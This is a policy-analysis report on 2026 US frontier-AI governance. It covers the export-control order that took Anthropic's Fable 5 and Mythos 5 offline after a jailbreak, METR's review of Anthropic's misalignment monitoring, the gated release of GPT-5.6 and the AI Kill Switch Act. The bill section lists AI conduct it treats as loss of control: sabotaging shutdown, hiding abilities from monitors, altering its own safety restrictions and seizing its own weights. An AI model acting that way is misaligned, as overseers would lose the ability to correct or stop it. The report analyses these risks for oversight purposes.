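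GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new Astra model. That month, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The episode is the best public evidence that an internal safety test can stop a finished commercial product. It is weaker evidence that the replacement was safe, because a company that has already missed one release date is under more pressure to pass the next model. To rule out that this pressure influenced the decision, an outsider would need both models' results on the same tests and the standard OpenAI had set before it ran them.

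### Should outsiders trust these decisions?

The developer has the weights, the test records and the engineers who understand them, so it can discover a problem before any customer does and act within hours. When Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations in July, no regulator could have known there was anything to stop. A developer can also choose a narrow remedy, such as a filter on one subject, where an outsider with less information might remove the whole model.

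However, the developer is judging its own product while its competitors are releasing theirs. At OpenAI, the person responsible for the company's commercial success also makes the final decision, and at Anthropic that person has one of the two votes. Ambiguous tests make this conflict of interest worse, because a result that proves neither safety nor danger leaves the decision to whoever has the authority. Anthropic's rewrite illustrates the problem, since the company gave competition as a reason for promising less.

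METR, an outside organisation, reviewed one such judgement, Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR had access to some material withheld from the public, and published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

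This supports Anthropic's decision to keep its models in service in July, but it offers little reassurance about later models. A model that is safe because it can't do serious damage becomes less safe as it grows more capable, unless the safeguards improve too. The withheld examples also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The fact that a developer knows more about its models is therefore a reason to trust it only if someone independent can see the same material.

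Anthropic now requires an outside review whenever a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The company announced in November that it had met the threshold for automated research, so this requirement will probably apply to its coming reports. The reviewers will not be able to stop a release, but they may publish their disagreements.

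### How far state law makes a promise binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies most fully to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk, according to the statute as quoted by METR. The compliance requirement is the important one because it makes breaking the framework a violation of the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

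Developers can decide which promises go into the legally required document. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless OpenAI adds enough protection. The harms it covers start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the level in the *Preparedness Framework*. But the promise to "halt further development" is in the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI says sometimes goes beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its promises to delay may not be enforceable under that part of the law either.

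SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This could apply to a company that publicly claimed to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it. But California cannot punish a developer for publicly replacing its policy with a weaker one, as Anthropic did with its voluntary policy in February. Even for the framework the law requires, a developer only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

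New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have given the state its own standard to enforce. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Under both laws, the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. Fines under the New York act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

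## How did the US government take two models offline in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law to override Anthropic's decision to release two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No administration had used export law to control access to an AI model before. The department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the models without a licence. It didn't order a withdrawal, but the company found no way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone.

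### From the launch to the return

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. By Friday the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to an official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the administration tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

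Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign national access to it, even inside the United States. Under the export rules, a foreign national is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, so the restriction also covered some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

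Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he gave no basis for them. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report, says the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. The accounts could both be right if Lutnick named a risk but gave no evidence for it, which would also fit Anthropic's complaint that the letter lacked specifics.

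American citizens and permanent residents could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and an American address or bank card doesn't prove citizenship. It also had only about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to both models and left its older models running.

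The government first eased the restrictions on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use the model, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Lutnick also exempted the foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because Commerce could list the organisations that would use it, which it could not do for Fable 5, a model meant for the general public.

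On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on the model until 7 July, after which they had to pay for each use.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the restored model is slightly more restricted for programmers than it was before.

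Anthropic also made promises about future models. It agreed to detect and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list is more detailed. Before broadly releasing any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, and help from its staff. It will also notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

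None of these promises gives the government a formal veto, and the executive order of 2 June had set up only voluntary cooperation. But when Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

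Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher the further it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, the more tasks it works for, the less effort it requires, and the easier it is to find. A shared scale would have been useful in June, when officials and the company had no agreed way to describe what Amazon had found. But Anthropic has an interest in how much weight the first criterion gets, because it thought the June case was trivial by that measure.

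### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, made the public case for the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his account, in which a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that when Anthropic refused, the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

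Anthropic said a narrow jailbreak had exposed a few minor software flaws, all of them already known. On the evening of the order, it complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find them too. In one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

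Other reports give some support to Sacks's account of a refusal. The official cited by Axios also described a failed request, and Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic doesn't mention a request in either of its statements. But these reports may all come from the same few officials, and they concern pausing or pulling the model. Only Sacks adds that Anthropic turned down the chance to fix it. Anthropic produced a fix within about two weeks of the order, which suggests that it could have started earlier, but also that fixing the model didn't require taking it away from everyone.

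The published evidence on how serious the jailbreak was favours Anthropic. Anthropic named the models it had tested, while the government released no evidence. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own researchers thought highly of safeguards that its order had treated as inadequate.

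The comparison shows that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, but not what Fable 5 might have done on a harder target with the same technique. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, so a small weakness in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than the same weakness in GPT-5.5's. Anthropic says the technique unlocked none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but outsiders can't check this without the report.

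The official who spoke to Axios gave a different reason: the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. If that was the reason, officials objected to the timing of the release, and no filter Anthropic could build would have been enough. The Next Web mentions another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but warns that this claim rests on anonymous sources.

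### How export law reached a chatbot

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Commerce's legal argument has to be pieced together from the provisions Lutnick cited.

1. The Export Administration Regulations cover physical goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information required to develop, produce or use another item. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau normally controls items through a public list. A Biden-era rule would have added model weights to it, but the Trump administration scrapped that rule in May 2025.
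2. An is-informed letter lets the bureau act without the list. It privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports, and the requirement applies at once, with no public consultation.
3. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela.
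4. Section 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
5. The deemed-export rule extends the controls to people inside the United States. A company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil has, in law, exported it to that person's home country.

The Commerce Department has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Such letters are often a first step towards a public rule.

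The June letter was far broader than section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in a handful of countries. Its licence requirement applied to every foreign national in the world. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services. But it finds no precedent for using that fear to justify a requirement that applies regardless of country or purpose.

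Some members of Congress also questioned the procedure. On 18 June, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked whether the department had completed the interagency consultation and public notice that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it claimed the authority to skip them.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

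Even if Commerce has the authority to control Fable 5 as a technology, the order covered ordinary users only if giving them access counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control.

| What is controlled | Why it might be an export | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Whoever receives them has the technology itself | Users never receive them |
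| The model's answers | An answer could contain information needed for a controlled item, such as hacking software | The letter covered whole models and specified no such item |
| Access to the running model | Commerce treated remote use as a "release" of the model | The bureau had long taken the opposite view of cloud software |

The law applies most clearly to the weights. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with them has access to the technology in the ordinary sense, so that part of the order probably had a sound legal basis. It was also the part most likely to backfire, because it could have denied access to some of the people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards.

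Rozenshtein thought the theory about answers was arguable when he wrote on 15 June, a day before the letter became public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which was written with access to the letter, points out that Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone build. Answers that a model has not yet written are also, at most, technology that someone might receive later, and the bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

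The last theory, based on access to the running model, is the broadest and the only one that would clearly cover everyone the order affected. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither the technology nor the source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets text back, not the weights, the design or the code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls treating this exchange as a release "a considerable stretch".

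Commerce's best reply would be that access to a model could gradually give away what its weights contain, through distillation. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign developers distil its models. The essay responds by comparing model access to object code under the same regulations. Programmers write readable source code, then convert it into object code for machines to run. Giving a foreign national in the United States source code can be a deemed export, but giving the same person object code is not, even though a patient expert can reconstruct much of the source from it. The essay argues that if this possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make access to a model one.

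The comparison is persuasive and may be too generous to Commerce, since someone with object code at least has the whole program. A defender of the order could object that an adversary wants a model that performs like Fable 5, whether or not it has the same weights. That would be a good reason to change the law, but it is little evidence of what the law already covers. The order also barred foreigners from asking even a single question, when a rule aimed at distillation could have targeted heavy users.

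In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology, but the bill was still pending in June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read it as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked the power to control remote use. A bill that only one chamber has passed is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, but both suggest that the bureau lacked this power.

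Other legal routes look no easier. The Treasury can impose sanctions under a separate emergency-powers law, and it already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has exempted "informational materials" from that law, which might protect a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control based on them. That would at least let other developers know what is restricted.

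If remote access counts as an export, any American company that sells AI tools over the internet to foreigners, or employs foreigners to maintain them, could receive a similar letter.

### The customer who sued

On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order and block its enforcement. Legion makes technology for litigation, had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada.

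Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises its argument that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that the model and its answers might qualify as protected informational materials. On the legal podcast *Rational Security*, Anderson, Frazier and colleagues (2026) wondered whether the courts would now define the government's power to switch a model on and off.

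Legion dropped the suit after access returned, so the case produced no ruling on whether answering a prompt is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Withdrawing the controls restored Legion's access to its model, but also spared the government from having to defend its theory.

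### The Pentagon's earlier fight with Anthropic

Many people suspected the order was a punishment because the same administration had tried to cut Anthropic out of government work less than four months earlier. The most detailed account of that attempt is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be declared a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic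 essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The same day, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The Pentagon formally designated the company under two laws, which led to two lawsuits in two courts.

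| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
| First ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the government's measures | 8 April: court declines to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |
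| What came next | Observers expected the government to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November |

Lin ruled that the measures she reviewed were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that the official reasons appeared to be a pretext. The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memo, dated three days after Hegseth announced his decision. The day after the designation became final, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found the email hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic as hostile.

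She also rejected the Pentagon's original fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. Once Anthropic has supplied a model for the Pentagon's systems, the company can't change it, shut it down or see how the military uses it. In this respect, the military's Claude was more like an open-weight model than like the hosted Fable 5, even though Anthropic never published its weights. During the lawsuit, the government narrowed its concern to the possibility that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

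The appeals court in Washington accepted that worry. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use for military work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

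MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the two rulings concern separate designations and that the government maintains they raise different issues. But the courts disagree about the Constitution as well as the statutes. Lin found a violation of Anthropic's right to free speech, while the appeals court found that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anyone who cites the Pentagon's conduct as proof of a vendetta is therefore relying on one of two conflicting rulings.

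### Was the June order retaliation?

The best evidence for retaliation is that the order applied to only one company. GPT-5.5 could also do what the Amazon report described, if Anthropic's tests are right, yet the government reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth also celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Sacks had previously called the company "woke" and accused it of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026).

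However, the order came from the Commerce Department and was prompted by a security report from Amazon. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from Anthropic's best model being taken offline. Anthropic had itself spent months describing Mythos as too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted by Kahn, argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon shouldn't be surprised when a government believes it.

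The government's treatment of OpenAI also weakens the claim somewhat, because officials had begun to restrict its model too. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Anthropic had received an order with criminal penalties, but if the officials' account is correct, that order followed an earlier request.

Another argument that the government was retaliating is weaker here than in the Pentagon case. In that case, Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage by Anthropic, because they kept working with the company. The government also worked with Anthropic every day in June, and cleared federal agencies to use Mythos 5 while the public was still locked out of Fable 5. But the stated fear in June was that foreign intelligence services would get the model, and officials could sincerely fear that while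 trusting Anthropic.

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, couldn't tell on the first night whether the government was campaigning against Anthropic or being extremely cautious about national security. Both could be true. A real security report probably started the affair, and months of hostility may have made officials quicker to issue an order and Anthropic slower to accept a request. Anthropic's lawsuit made the Pentagon's motives clearer by forcing the government to produce its records, including the four-page memo. Legion's suit might have forced Commerce to do the same, but it ended once Fable 5 was back.

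## What powers has Washington used or proposed since then?

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on powerful new models. The order relied on voluntary cooperation and disclaimed any power to license them. After using export law against Anthropic, the administration turned to requests. OpenAI responded to one by holding back its next model from the public for 13 days. Members of Congress have also drafted bills that would let officials block a model.

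### What Executive Order 14409 says

Much of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is about defending computer networks. Section 3 covers new AI models and gave the government 60 days to prepare two things.

One is a classified set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The tests concern only hacking, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

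The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes the 30 days as a period before public release. But under the order, they come before the release to trusted partners, and there is no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. If the government takes all 30 days and the partners then get two weeks, the public gets the model 44 days after the government does.

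The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, its cybersecurity agency) share the job of designing the tests and the framework. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, although it has been the most visible in practice.

The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This doesn't stop an agency from using its powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Commerce relied on export law against Anthropic, so it arguably acted against the spirit of the order but not its text. Section 5 also states that the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer would struggle to use the disclaimer in court.

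### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

By late June OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, and the framework was still more than a month from completion. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios's source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

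OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to about 20 partners. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said only that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. It also said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

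OpenAI's own rules did not require the restriction. In tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but didn't turn them into a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI placed it below its "Critical" threshold for hacking. In its announcement, OpenAI presented a phased release as a sensible precaution, but Altman wrote on X that the company had been planning an open launch and called the change "bad news".

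Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. The restricted stage lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for in his memo.

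### An unpublished framework

On 4 August the administration showed its framework to a group of companies that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The administration had no plans to show the framework to anyone else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right later asked for the framework to be published, in a letter reported by Semafor.

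The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it sent only a list of the 30 records, totalling 60 pages, that it was withholding.

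Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government pointed to a draft of an executive order from May as the legal basis. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to its partners, and the latest from 17 September. Officials therefore began clearing partners before the framework existed and were still doing so ten weeks after GPT-5.6 became public.

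The government cites national security, confidential customer lists and the privacy of presidential communications. The customer lists are a fair reason to withhold the partners' names, but not the rules themselves, which several companies have already seen. The seven pages may contain details of the classified tests, but officials could black those out. The government says it can't release any part of the documents separately, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim.

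### Is this licensing in practice?

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, called the executive order a de facto involuntary licensing regime in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. It complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same view. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, the center's vice-president for technology policy, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But he argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else may have it. He considers the programme voluntary "in name only" because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. He also warns that a president could secretly give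 one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other's. Conner offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but nobody outside the government and the companies could currently detect it.

Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant this power openly, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) also raises questions that the secrecy leaves open, such as which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

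A licence normally means that the law forbids something until an official permits it, and punishes anyone who doesn't wait. No known law forbade OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company described its situation as voluntary. According to Axios's source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost its models, so fear of similar treatment can't fully explain its cooperation. An essay in Just Security points out that companies often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest.

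The White House says it grants no permission, but this is hard to reconcile with its own records. Officials sent companies messages about which customers were cleared, which they would have no reason to do if the companies alone decided the scope of a release. The threat of punishment was also credible, since officials say Anthropic had refused a request two weeks before the export order.

"Licensing in practice" is therefore a fair description of how the early partners got GPT-5.6. That description is less well supported for the public release, because OpenAI never tested what would happen if it went ahead without the government's agreement. OpenAI also had no published conditions to meet and no formal decision to appeal, both of which an ordinary licensing system would have provided. A developer that disagrees with an informal request has little to challenge in court.

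### A request about research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. That week the NSA also urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

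This request concerned research, not a deployed model, so no customer lost access. The danger also lay more in the findings than in the model, because nobody can take back a published method of breaking a code. Executive Order 14409 has no procedure for asking a company to stop research.

On 5 December the two companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

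A White House body called the SI Force has also given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026 two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill would give the Department of Homeland Security a power designed for the purpose.

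The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that offers a covered AI system to others through an API or hosted service and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. An AI system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A new developer with a dangerous model and few customers would fall outside the bill. So would a company that only published its model's weights for download, unless a court considered a download site similar to a hosted service. Homeland Security could close these gaps, since it would have to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year.

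A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from answering, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. When it writes the detailed rules, the department must consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. The measures range from slowing the system or reducing its computing power, to disabling one capability, to suspending the system, to shutting it down. Operations that depend on the system could move to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies.

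The emergency power applies only after a "covered incident", which the bill defines as any of four events:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
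- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without authorisation. The bill calls this a "loss-of-control scenario".

Only the second requires any damage. The fourth is so broad that it could include fairly minor misbehaviour, such as an AI agent working around a restriction to finish a task. The bill relies on officials to respond in proportion. None of the four counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

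An emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, up to a complete shutdown, and reports to Congress.
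3. The company carries out the order as soon as practicable, preserves the weights and records, and notifies users where it can. The department then verifies that the company has complied.
4. The company has 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime.
5. The department has five days to decide. If it doesn't answer, the petition has failed.
6. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

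If the bill had applied to the June case, Anthropic would have had until the evening of Sunday 14 June to petition. It would have received an answer by 19 June, or the lack of one would have counted as a refusal. The bill sets no deadline for the court, which might not have ruled before the model returned on 1 July. It also doesn't say how long an order lasts or what a company must show to have it lifted. Officials could keep a model offline until a court intervened by doing nothing.

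The department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. At the higher rate, a company that just met the $500 million threshold would owe the equivalent of a year's revenue from the technology after 25 days. The department would first have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

### Would the bill have covered June and July?

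Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Neither event fits the bill's definition of a covered incident well.

Nobody has reported that Fable 5 resisted a shutdown in June, hid anything from its monitors or caused damage on the scale the bill requires. The jailbreak isn't what people usually mean by losing control of a machine, because a jailbroken model follows a goal that a person has given it. An official could still try to call it a loss of control, since Anthropic didn't intend the model to do what Amazon's researchers got it to do. But the researchers were looking for weaknesses, so the exclusion for testing would probably apply. The emergency power also requires an incident that "has occurred", and the government feared what foreign intelligence services might do later.

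Homeland Security would probably have had no power to act in June. Commerce could still have sent its letter, because the bill leaves export law unchanged.

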